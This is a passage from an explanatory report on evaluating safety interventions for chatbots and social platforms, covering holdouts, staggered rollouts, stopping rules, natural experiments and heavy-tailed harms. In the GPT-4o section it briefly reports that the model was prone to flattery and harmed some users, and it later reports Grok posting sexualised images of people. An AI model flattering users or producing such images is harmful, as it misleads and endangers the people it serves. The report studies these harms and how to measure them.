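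A company can hold out a single intervention or all of them together. Holding out all of them measures their combined effect better than adding up the results of separate trials, because companies launch the changes that looked good in their trials, and some of those looked good by luck. Suppose a company tests many changes that each reduce harmful replies by 1%, with a standard error of one percentage point, and launches only those with a statistically significant reduction. The launched changes will show an average reduction of 2.5% in their trials. After ten launches, the trial results add up to 25%, but the true reduction is about 10%.

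This problem, known as the winner's curse, is common. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight new tests of popular website changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were much smaller than previously reported, and only two were statistically significant in the expected direction.

Interventions can also overlap because safeguards often guard against the same failure, although Eppo, which sells software for experiments, considers worries about interactions between product changes usually overblown. Suppose a chatbot with no protection would give 1,000 dangerous replies. Retraining prevents 90% of them and a filter blocks 90% of the rest, so users receive 10. Withholding either safeguard alone raises the number to 100, so each seems to prevent only 90 dangerous replies, even though together they prevent 990.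 A company that relied on the separate holdouts might conclude that it could do without either safeguard and remove both.

### Holding out content and holding out users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, holds out content. It says it leaves up a small subset of posts that violate its rules for at most seven days before enforcing the rules on them, so that it can compare them with posts it acts on immediately. It never delays enforcement against severe violations such as child exploitation imagery.

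The comparison estimates the effect of removing a post now rather than up to a week later. This can be close to the full effect of removal on how many people see the post. If interest in a post halves every day, it gets 99% of its lifetime views in the first week, so leaving it up for seven days captures almost all the views that immediate removal would have prevented. If interest halves only every month, as it might for a page that sells fake investments, the first week contains 15% of the views and the holdout misses most of the benefit.

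A seven-day delay in enforcement is much less useful for measuring effects on people. Suppose enforcement saves a typical user from seeing ten violating posts a year, and Meta holds out one post in a thousand. That user then sees an extra 0.01 posts a year, far too few to change how she feels or behaves. The holdout can't detect harms that build up over months of exposure, because every user sees nearly the same mix of content. It can show whether authors post less in the days after a removal, but not whether the effect lasts.

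For an AI company, the closest equivalent would be to delay some account bans and record what the accounts do in the meantime. It couldn't delay a filter on a chatbot's replies in the same way, because a user who has read a dangerous answer can keep it.

To measure how a filter affects users, a company has to withhold it from some of them. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two such trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Half of the users in each trial had a filter against offensive content, and the other half saw everything. In the first trial, the filter acted only after a user had reported a comment, by which time many people had already read it, and it reduced views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, the filter used software that scored posts and comments as soon as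 they appeared, and it reduced views of offensive posts by 95% and of offensive comments by about 70%.

Neither filter detectably changed how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts and comments they produced. An analysis that followed 40,000 users from the second trial for 200 days found similar results. Grüning and Katsaros think the filters failed to change behaviour because they worked invisibly, so users never learnt that anyone had objected to what they wrote. They cite a Facebook study in which users posted fewer similar comments after the company removed one of their comments and told them, but not after it hid one without telling them.

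Another possible explanation is that offensive posts were rare. In the second trial, they made up only about one in 1,700 of the posts that unfiltered users viewed, so removing nearly all of them barely changed what people saw. The trials measured activity on Nextdoor, not well-being, so they don't show whether the filter spared anyone distress.

### Effects that change sign

Facebook's minimum integrity holdout lasted much longer. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the formula that ranked the feeds of a random group of users. These terms lower the rank of posts that the company considers bad, regardless of how many clicks they are predicted to get. According to Cunningham and colleagues, disabling two of them had the biggest impact: "clickbait" (headlines that tease readers into clicking) and "adsfarm" (websites that exist mainly to show advertisements).

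After one month, the users with fewer quality terms were more active by most measures. For example, they saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from an internal Facebook document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and they don't say how large the later decline was. If Facebook had ended the experiment after a month, it would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity.

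Despite the holdout's name, these outcomes measure activity, not harm. A user may lose money to a scam and still use Facebook every day, and someone who leaves because of dull headlines may be better off. The two-year result suggests that the quality terms helped keep users, which gives the company a commercial reason to retain the terms, but it doesn't show that they protected anybody. The terms that mattered most targeted annoying rather than dangerous content, so the result provides little evidence about filters against threats or fraud.

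Facebook found another reversal when it sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. Those users used Facebook less at first. The company's analysts, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), suspected that users would be more satisfied and eventually return, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Usage slowly recovered, and by the end of the year it was higher than under the old policy. The YouTube experiment described earlier, in which demoting trashy videos eventually increased viewing, followed the same pattern.

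In all three cases, the less exploitative version looked worse at first and better later. But the industry experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop suspected that the public literature exaggerates how common such reversals are, because surprising results are more likely to be published. Researchers at Microsoft searched their own experiments for a significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none.

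Changes in size are much more common. When Pinterest tested badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% soon after the start to 2.5% later. Effects can also grow. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in how social media rank posts can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily use. If the effect grows exponentially toward its final size, a two-week experiment captures about 28% of it and a six-month holdout about 98%. Nobody has established a comparable half-life for emotional dependence on a chatbot, so an AI company wouldn't know in advance how long to run a holdout.

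### What goes wrong over months

A holdout starts as a fair comparison but tends to become less fair over time, partly because the treatment keeps changing. Sigerson and colleagues describe cumulative holdouts, in which the company keeps adding features for everyone except the held-out users. After a year, the comparison shows the combined effect of all the changes in the order they were made, but not which ones helped or what the latest version would have done if people had used it from the start.

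Recommendation algorithms change even if nobody edits them, because they learn from what users do. This is a bigger problem for AI companies, which may replace a model every few weeks. If held-out users stay on last year's model, they also miss newer models' improvements in mathematics and coding, and some will leave for that reason. The comparison then mixes the effect of the safety intervention with the effect of these other improvements. As in shorter trials, a safeguard that works separately from the model is easier to test. Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot makers may face the same difficulties as other platforms in judging long-term effects, but none of the long experiments they describe involves a chatbot.

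A holdout can also break without anyone noticing. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* warns that companies usually analyse a holdout in detail only at the end, and recommends checking it regularly, such as every month. In a safety holdout, an unnoticed fault could leave people with less protection than the company intended, as well as spoiling the data.

People also move between groups. Companies normally assign accounts rather than people to groups, so a held-out user who opens a new account will almost certainly be outside a 1% holdout. Users who switch probably differ from those who stay, but if they were alike and a fifth of the held-out users had switched by the end of the year, the measured difference would be a fifth too small at that point. Bans cause a particularly awkward version of this problem. They remove offenders from the protected group but not from the held-out group,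 so a company that compares only active accounts is comparing different kinds of people.

Changing the content users see can affect who stays active. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in India in which a platform replaced part of some users' personalised feeds with randomly drawn content. The users who had previously seen the most toxic content reduced the number of posts they viewed by 23%, more than other users did. The paper warns that such policies might drive problematic users to other platforms, where they could do harm.

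Another difficulty is that held-out users share a platform with protected ones. *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023) makes this point about an experiment in which a social media company turned off ranking for a small group of users for a few weeks. For years, ranking had influenced what people posted, so the users without it still saw posts written for a ranked feed. The experiment therefore couldn't show what the platform would be like if it had never ranked anything.

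A small holdout can greatly underestimate an intervention's effect when the benefits spill over to people who don't have it. In the previous section's example, harm would be 10 per 100,000 if nobody had the safety intervention. The intervention reduced harm among its own users by 2 per 100,000 and, once everyone had it, among all users by another 3. In a 1% holdout, nearly everyone around a held-out user has the intervention, so harm is about 7 per 100,000 in the holdout and 5 among everyone else. The company therefore measures an effect of 2 when the full effect is 5. Extending the holdout for years doesn't help. The company would have to hold out whole schools or regions, which leaves more people unprotected.

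Finally, a safety team that learns from past holdouts is learning from a biased sample, because companies choose which holdouts to keep. Maintaining an old version of a product is expensive, so companies tend to reserve long holdouts for the changes they consider most important, and the results may not apply to more ordinary changes. Teams also use their own judgement to decide which experiments are worth continuing, and they may draw on information that nobody recorded.

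### How many people a holdout harms

Suppose 14 in every 100,000 users would come to harm each year without a safeguard, and the safeguard prevents a tenth of those cases. If the company withholds it for a year from 10.7 million people, the number per arm in the earlier sample-size calculation, about 1,500 of them will come to harm instead of 1,350. The company will have caused, or at least failed to prevent, about 150 cases.

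It can cut this number by almost half. The earlier calculation assumed two groups of equal size, but a company with a billion users can compare the holdout with everyone else. The comparison group then adds almost no chance variation, and 5.6 million held-out users are enough. If *p* is the yearly risk without the safeguard and *c* is the share of harm that it prevents, the number of held-out users is approximately

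*n* = 7.85 / (*c*²*p*)

Each of them faces an added risk of *cp*, so the expected number of additional people harmed is

*n* × *cp* = 7.85 / *c*

The base rate *p* cancels out. A rarer harm requires more held-out users, but each of them is in less danger.

| Share of harm the safeguard prevents | Held-out users needed for a year, if the risk is 14 in 100,000 | Additional people harmed |
|---|---|---|
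| 10% | 5.6 million | 79 |
| 25% | 900,000 | 31 |
| 50% | 224,000 | 16 |

Holdouts therefore do the most harm when they test safeguards that are weak but have some effect. Withholding a safeguard that does nothing harms nobody.

The case against a holdout is that it denies some people a safeguard the company believes would protect them, usually without asking or telling them, so that others can benefit from what the company learns. Doctors would not normally withhold a treatment known to work from patients who hadn't agreed to go without it. The law rules out holdouts for some safeguards, such as the crisis referrals that California requires companion chatbots to give suicidal users. And when the benefit is obvious, as with removing images of child abuse, the company would learn too little from a holdout to justify the harm.

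The case for a holdout is that the benefit of most safeguards is unknown and some may do harm, like the online course in the American suicide-prevention trial. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a milder example. In 2022 a Chinese video platform had 28 celebrities record short videos asking viewers to go to sleep, and promoted them between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of its users. Over the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for several weeks afterward.

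Luo and colleagues believe that the recommendation algorithm learned from the reminders that many viewers enjoy videos of celebrities, and then showed them more. The effect is surprisingly large given that the platform promoted at most one reminder to each user, so other researchers should try to reproduce it. More time on an app also doesn't necessarily harm health. But the campaign's stated purpose was to reduce late-night use, and without a control group the platform could easily have presented it as a success.

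Averages can also hide harm to some users. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, showing users random content almost halved the toxic posts seen by the most exposed users, who had been seeing 38 a month. The least exposed users saw 3 more a month, up from about 10.

A rough calculation can estimate when a holdout is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose the safeguard most likely prevents 1.4 harms per 100,000 users a year, but with probability *q* it causes 1.4 instead. The holdout has 5.6 million people in a product with a billion users. Withholding the safeguard from them is expected to harm a net 79 × (1 − 2*q*) people. If the safeguard is harmful, the holdout has an 80% chance of detecting this, and withdrawing the safeguard a year sooner spares 14,000 people. The holdout is therefore expected to spare 0.8 × 14,000 × *q*, or 11,200*q*, people. The expected numbers harmed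 and spared are equal when *q* is about 0.7%, so even a small chance that the safeguard backfires can justify the holdout.

This calculation assumes that the company can observe the harm and will act on the result. If a holdout records only visits and clicks, people face the same risk, but the company doesn't learn whether anyone was hurt. Before withholding a protection, a company should therefore be able to show how it will measure the harm, for instance through the health records discussed earlier.

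People also tend to object less to ordinary trials than to holdouts, though trials can leave more users unprotected. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook note, describes a planned month-long test of three measures to slow the spread of inflammatory posts and misinformation in countries at risk of violence. The measures would reach 3% of users, with another 1% as a control group, and the remaining 96% would not get them either. The note described all three measures as having "proven effects", so the usual objection to holdouts would apply to the 96% at least as much as to the control group.

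### Ways to reduce the cost

A staggered rollout gives everyone the safeguard, but in a random order. Suppose a company with a billion users releases it to a quarter of them each week. For three weeks, only some users have it, and the company can compare them with those still waiting. By the formula for rare harms, the company has about a 99% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in a harm that affects 14 in 100,000 people a year, if the safeguard works from the first day.

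Users in the later groups also spend a combined 29 million person-years without the safeguard, and about 400 more of them come to harm than if everyone had got it at once. That is more additional harm than in the year-long holdout of 10.7 million users. But many companies already release changes gradually to catch technical faults, and choosing the order at random then adds no harm. The main drawback is that the comparison ends when the last group gets the safeguard. A three-week rollout can't reveal effects that take six months to appear, so the company may still need a small holdout.

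Stopping rules limit how long a holdout continues after the answer has become clear. If a company checks the results every quarter and stops at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 13% chance over four checks of seeing a significant difference when there is none. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires stronger evidence at earlier checks. With four checks, the difference must exceed 4.05 standard errors at the first, 2.86 at the second, 2.34 at the third and 2.02 at the fourth.

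Suppose the company plans a year-long holdout of 5.6 million people for a safeguard that prevents 10% of harm, but the safeguard actually prevents 20%. A check after six months then has about an 86% chance of ending the holdout, which would spare almost 80 people from harm. Stopping rules work less well when the data arrive late. With a three-month delay like the one in the suicide-prevention trial, the six-month check would cover only about three months of harm.

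A company that applies the rule itself has reasons to interpret the results in its own favour. Online platforms rarely have the independent monitoring that is common in medicine. When Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider offensive replies, the control group never saw the prompt. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) describes a careful ethics review before the experiment, but Twitter's own staff did the review.

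At Nextdoor, the outside researchers controlled the analysis and could publish whatever they found. The company checked the manuscript only for factual errors about the platform and for confidential information. But their university's ethics board approved the first study in May 2023 and the second in October 2024, each time months after Nextdoor had started the trial. A board that reviews a study this late can protect users' data, but it can't decide beforehand whether the company should withhold the filter.

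Companies can also ask users for consent. Meta invited adult Facebook and Instagram users to join its experiments around the 2020 American election. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, participants gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta gave outside researchers virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence their work. One group of participants got a chronological feed, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources in their feeds rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Consent makes an experiment with this kind of risk much easier to defend, but the results then apply to volunteers, and people who know they have less protection may behave more carefully.

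The last option is to exempt severe harms, as Meta does. An AI company could keep its protections against child abuse and weapons instructions for everyone and withhold from the holdout group only safeguards whose benefit is in doubt, such as break reminders or repeated crisis referrals. This greatly reduces the danger to held-out users, but the holdout then provides no evidence about how well the company protects people from the worst harms.

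## Natural experiments when nobody can be held out

Most safety interventions reach all users at once, or everyone in a group such as minors, and the company keeps no holdout. Investigators must then rely on a natural experiment, a change they did not assign but which separates similar groups or periods well enough to compare them. The four common designs each replace randomisation with an assumption about what would have happened without the change, and their results are only as reliable as that assumption.

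### Interrupted time series

The simplest design needs only a series of measurements and the date of the change. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), which examines how ChatGPT's launch affected the programming site Stack Overflow, divides such a series into the earlier trend, the immediate jump and the later trend:

*Yₜ* = *a* + *bt* + *cDₜ* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*Dₜ*

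*T* is the date of the change, and *Dₜ* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. Investigators project the old trend, *a* + *bt*, forward to estimate what would have happened without the change. *c* is the immediate effect, and *d* is the change in slope.

Suppose weekly reports of scams written with a chatbot fall by 2 each week, from 118 to 100 over ten weeks, and the company then adds a filter. Over the next ten weeks, reports average 85 a week. The earlier trend alone would have brought the average down to 89, so the estimated effect of the filter is 4 fewer reports a week. Comparing 85 with the earlier average of 109 would put the effect at 24, because it ignores the trend.

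The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Investigators can partly check this by repeating the analysis with false dates for the change. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) used this check on web traffic, not harm. A measure of the visits ChatGPT sent to a set of web pages jumped by 82% when the pages' owner tried to attract more of them, and the standard test gave a *p*-value of 0.001. But the measure had made jumps of similar size in the preceding 26 weeks, before the owner intervened. Taking these into account raised the *p*-value to 0.16.

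### Difference-in-differences and state chatbot laws

A comparison group can show that something other than the intervention caused a change. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), the trend in petitions' outcomes seemed to turn upwards after the platform began testing an AI feature. The comparison countries showed the same pattern, so the feature was probably not the cause.

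Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated group's. Suppose one group of states passes a chatbot law and another does not, and hospitals record these numbers of visits for self-harm per 100,000 teenagers:

| | Year before the law | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with the law | 200 | 170 | −30 |
| States without it | 100 | 80 | −20 |

The estimated effect is −30 − (−20), or 10 fewer visits. The two groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law both would have changed by the same amount. If they would instead have changed by the same percentage, visits in the first group would have fallen by 20% to 160 without the law, so the law would have added 10 visits. Two years of data can't show which assumption is right, but data from several earlier years can help by showing whether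 the groups used to change by similar amounts or similar percentages.

Researchers could use this design to study chatbot laws in American states. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), 16 states had passed such laws by the end of July 2026, many of them modelled on California's. Most of the proposals share provisions such as crisis referrals and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. When the laws take effect on different dates, researchers can compare states where a law is in force with states where one has yet to start.

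States whose laws have already started make a worse comparison than states whose laws haven't. Suppose a law reduces visits by 5 per 100,000 in its first year and by another 5 in its second, and State A's law starts a year before State B's. In the year that B's law starts, visits fall by 5 per 100,000 in both states, so comparing them makes B's law appear to have no effect.

A company may also find it easier to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which would remove the contrast between states. Several provisions take effect together, so an estimate would measure their combined effect. Many of the laws require companies to report safety data, but there are no comparable data from before the law or from states without one. Investigators would need records that every state already keeps, such as hospital visits and death certificates.

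The effect could easily be too small to detect in such records. A state with a million teenagers and 200 visits per 100,000 has 2,000 visits a year. If chatbots contribute to 2% of them and the law prevents a quarter of those, it prevents 10 visits a year, while the yearly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 45. Few researchers, if any, have published an evaluation of these laws, and JCOTS finds little scientific evidence linking particular chatbot features to harm across the population.

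### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

The best-known natural experiment on an AI safety restriction concerns Replika, a companion app. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Replika strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide, including adults. Companions that had previously flirted with users began replying "let's change the subject". In late March the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

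De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. They classified each post's tone with language models and searched for mentions of mental health problems using a list of phrases such as "I feel alone".

| | Before 3 February | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
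| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

De Freitas and colleagues then used two comparisons to check whether the change in tone was an ordinary fluctuation. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022, a difference-in-differences of 12 points. Compared with a different Replika update in June 2023, the difference was 15 points. The change is therefore unlikely to be one that normally happens in February or after an update.

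The evidence on mental health is weaker because the earlier rate is based on only four posts. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.33%. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, but 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Reddit moderators had responded to the uproar with links to suicide prevention hotlines, which may have encouraged people to discuss the subject.

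A more serious weakness is that the study draws conclusions about all users from those who post. Suppose a community has 10,000 members, of whom 500 are in distress, and a tenth of each group posts in a normal month. Distressed people then make up 50 of 1,000 posters, or 5%. Now suppose an update makes nobody feel worse, but half of the distressed members post to complain. Distressed people then make up 250 of 1,200 posters, or 21%. At Replika the number of posts per day quadrupled, so the mix of people posting may well have changed. The 3,784 people whose posts De Freitas and colleagues analysed were only about 0.15% of the app's 2.5 million active users.

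People who post about ChatGPT can differ greatly from its users as a whole. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that emotional engagement with the chatbot played a part in at least 30.5% of Reddit complaints about GPT-5, whereas another study had estimated that it made up 1.8% of ChatGPT use. The paper interprets this gap as a sign of how strongly the change affected emotionally engaged users. The gap also means that complaints are a poor guide to how many users a change affects.

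Following the same people over time removes confounding by stable differences between them. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares what social media users wrote in the year before and the year after they started using AI companions, and does the same for three comparison groups. Events around the time people started can still confound the results.

De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data alone can't establish causation, and they ran further studies to support their explanation. In one survey, 101 Replika users rated themselves as closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In another, 120 users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, car or brand, but less than a pet.

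Two randomised experiments tested how people react to updates. In the first, 320 users of various companion apps imagined that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. On a 100-point scale, users' mourning was 51 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. When the company also offered the old version back, mourning fell from 51 to 39. The second experiment, with 302 users, found that even an improvement could cause mourning. It was 40 when the companion could now talk to, and fall in love with, many more people at once, compared with 14 when nothing changed.

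These experiments show that the changes described to participants affected their answers. But participants were predicting how they would feel about an imagined update, which people may do badly. They also rated mourning, not depression or suicidal thoughts.

Together, the studies make it very likely that a safety restriction caused distress to some users. They don't show how many users were distressed or for how long. De Freitas and colleagues also didn't measure how many minors the restriction protected, so their results don't show whether it did more harm than good.

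### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions. Companies made half of these changes for safety or regulatory reasons. Nineteen of the 30 had enough data for an interrupted time series. The analysis used about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it, and adjusted for trends in three unrelated communities, including one about films and one about mental health.

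After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% (interval 0.3% to 21%). For suicidal expression, the estimated increase was 11.5% (interval −1% to 25%). This increase was larger when the disruption removed something users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to roleplay.

These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of a typical change because, apart from complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction. The measures also rely on word patterns, so posts about a companion that had "died" could be counted as grief or suicidal thoughts even if the writer was mainly angry at the company. The mix of people posting could also have changed, as it could have at Replika.

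OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice. In August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5 without notice, but restored it for paying users after protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to developers. The first withdrawal was a product upgrade, not a safety measure, but it is relevant to safety because GPT-4o was prone to flattery and Sam Altman has acknowledged that the model harmed some users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports.

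Most research on the withdrawals describes the protests. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). They came from 381 accounts over nine days, and about 27% showed emotional attachment to the model, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. The posts help explain why people were upset, but the study has no earlier period or comparison group, and only people who cared about the model would have used the hashtag. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) compared Reddit discussions of AI companions before and after the GPT-5 update. It found an immediate jump in talk about model changes, but describes this result as "not causal".

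Testing the models' replies is also inconclusive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 replies from GPT-4o and two later models and found no significant difference in empathy. Users may have missed something other than empathy, or the scoring may not have captured what they valued.

OpenAI could learn more with difference-in-differences. It knows who used GPT-4o every day, and could compare how their well-being changed after February 2026 with how it changed for equally heavy users of newer models. It would have to follow both groups for months, since grief over a lost companion comes immediately, while any relief from dependence may come slowly. The 14 days that Do and colleagues studied would be long enough to detect the harm from withdrawing a model, but could easily miss the benefit.

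### Regression discontinuity and Character.AI's age limit

Some safeguards apply only above or below a threshold. Regression discontinuity compares people just above the threshold with people just below it. This assumes that the two groups are alike except for the safeguard and that people can't choose their side.

Character.AI created an age threshold when it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. People a month under 18 are similar in many ways to people a month over, but only the older group can still have these chats. Turning 18 can also change other things, such as access to adult services and other websites. Researchers can account for this by measuring the difference in outcomes between the two age groups before the ban and subtracting it from the difference afterwards.

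False ages are harder to deal with. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) points out that young people can easily sign up to Character.AI with a false age. Suppose 1,000 users on each side of the threshold score 3.0 for dependence on the chatbot, and the ban has no effect. Then 250 younger users who score 4.0 open new accounts and claim to have just turned 18. The average above the threshold rises to 3.2, so the ban seems to have reduced dependence by 0.2 points. An unusually large number of accounts just above 18 would be a warning sign. Using only birth dates recorded before the company announced the ban in October 2025 would avoid this error, but would not correct false ages given earlier.

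Even a perfect study would measure the ban's effect only on users close to 18. A 13-year-old might benefit more from the ban, or lose more.

Few researchers, if any, have published such a study. There is some evidence that age restrictions have a downside. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) draws on teenagers' accounts of companion apps. One teenager wrote that an app had helped with their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". Others wanted limits on sexual content without losing emotional support. Such accounts show what investigators should measure, but not whether the restrictions leave teenagers better or worse off on average.

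Companies could also apply the design to their filters. Suppose a filter blocks requests that a classifier scores at 0.80 or higher for fraud risk. Requests scoring 0.79 and 0.81 are probably very similar. If 12% of users just below the threshold go on to defraud someone and 9% of those just above it do, the filter reduces fraud among these users by 3 percentage points. The company should use each person's first request, because users who reword a blocked request until it passes are choosing their side of the threshold. The result is also weak evidence of the filter's effect on requests that score 0.99, which may come from more determined offenders.

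### Synthetic control and sexualised images

Sometimes no single comparison group resembles the treated one closely enough. The synthetic control method combines several into a weighted average that matches the treated group's history. Suppose a product has 50 cases of harm a month before it adds a safeguard, and two products without the safeguard have 30 and 60. Giving the product with 30 cases a weight of one third and the other a weight of two thirds produces an average of 50. If those two products later have 36 and 57 cases, the weighted average is still 50, so a fall to 44 in the treated product suggests that the safeguard prevented 6 cases a month. In practice, investigators choose weights that match the treated product over many earlier months.

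The method assumes that the product would have continued to match the comparison products without the safeguard, and that the safeguard doesn't affect those other products. Other companion apps would be a poor comparison for Character.AI after its ban, because the excluded teenagers may have moved to them.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied sexual images made with AI without the consent of the people shown. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large website for sharing them, shut down. They followed three other sites for 48 weeks and compared the sites' forums for deepfakes or requests with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the same sites' other pornographic forums.

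Activity rose instead of falling. One site, unnamed in the study, had 737 more deepfake posts a week than its synthetic control. A forum for adult requests on the message board 4chan had 3,294 more posts a week. Of 1,000 opening posts sampled from that forum, 86% asked for nonconsensual sexual images of someone, and most targets seemed to be private individuals.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether these gaps could be due to chance by repeating the analysis as if each of the other forums had been the target. The unnamed site's deepfake forum diverged the most of 27 forums, giving a *p*-value of 1/27, or 0.037. The 4chan forum also diverged the most, but of only 10 forums, so its *p*-value could not be lower than 0.1.

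The study provides fairly good evidence that the two events did not quickly suppress deepfakes on these sites. Its evidence is weaker that they caused the increase or that activity moved from MrDeepfakes. The unnamed site's posts began to diverge in March, before either event, and better or cheaper image generators could have increased deepfakes without affecting other pornography. MrDeepfakes had received 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. It was probably busier towards the end, and posts on the two sites may not be comparable, but an extra 737 a week on one other site looks more like growth than migration. The study also found no evidence that the sites were taking images down, so the results may be a poor guide to the effects of a law that authorities enforce.

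Evidence on restrictions that AI companies introduced themselves is weaker. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by AI Forensics, found that about half of the images xAI's chatbot Grok posted on the social network X around the end of December 2025 showed people in minimal attire. By mid-January the share was below 10%. The timing suggests that new safeguards had an effect, but X had also limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, which changed who was making the requests, and regulators had begun to investigate. The share also doesn't show how many such images remained, and Grok's separate app could still produce far more explicit ones.

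A later restriction might allow a better comparison. DW reports that X said it would block Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. Investigators could compare countries with and without the block, before and after it began. They would have to count victims by country of residence, because someone in an unblocked country can make images of people living in any country.

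### Tests before and after ChatGPT's teen mode

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens as a natural experiment. The institute's testers sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026 and the second began on 25 August, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

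The results, published in October, help check OpenAI's promises. After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the mental health tests where it should have. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts on which testers had discussed sensitive subjects for weeks.

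However, the tests measure how ChatGPT responds to testers and don't show how teenagers fare. The alerts also suggest that ChatGPT can treat a new test account differently from a real teenager's account with a long history. The change in responses may also have come from an update to the model between the two rounds rather than from teen mode. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would help to separate the effect of teen mode from that of a model update.

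The testers' adult accounts never switched to teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13, so real teenagers who register as adults may never get the new protections. OpenAI introduced the mode gradually. If the order in which users got it was unrelated to their risk, the company could compare the well-being of teenagers who got it early with that of teenagers still waiting.

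## What these methods miss about tail harms

All the methods described so far estimate averages or rates from harms that occur often enough to count. Tail harms are so rare that a study may never observe one, but so large that they make up much of the expected damage. Examples would be an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, or the release of a pathogen by someone who had a model's help.

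Suppose each incident involving an AI product costs society 1 unit, except for one in a million, which costs 10 million. The expected cost per incident is

0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 10,000,000 ≈ 11

The rare kind accounts for 10 of these 11 units, or about 91%. But a study of 100,000 incidents has a 90% chance of containing none of them. In that case, every incident in the study causes exactly 1 unit of harm, so the estimated average is 1 and the usual confidence interval has zero width. If the study includes one rare incident, the estimated average is about 101. The estimates would be right on average over many studies, but any single study comes out either 11 times too low or at least 9 times too high.

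Trials that count harms instead of adding up their costs have the same problem, though it is harder to see. A catastrophe adds one to the count, just as a minor fraud does.

### Heavy-tailed distributions

A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few extreme values can dominate the total. Heights are not heavy-tailed, since the tallest person in a stadium barely affects the average. Wealth is, because one billionaire can own more than everyone else in the stadium. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of losses larger than *x* is

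P(*X* > *x*) = *x*^(−*α*)

where the smallest loss is 1. If *α* is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the total. If *α* is larger, the biggest losses matter less, and the mean is *α*/(*α* − 1). If *α* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

A sample mean misleads when the true mean depends on extreme values that most samples don't contain. In an "80/20" distribution, a fifth of the cases account for 80% of the total. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that about nine in ten observations from such a distribution lie below the true mean. According to *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), an average from this distribution needs over a billion times as many observations as one from a bell curve to be equally reliable.

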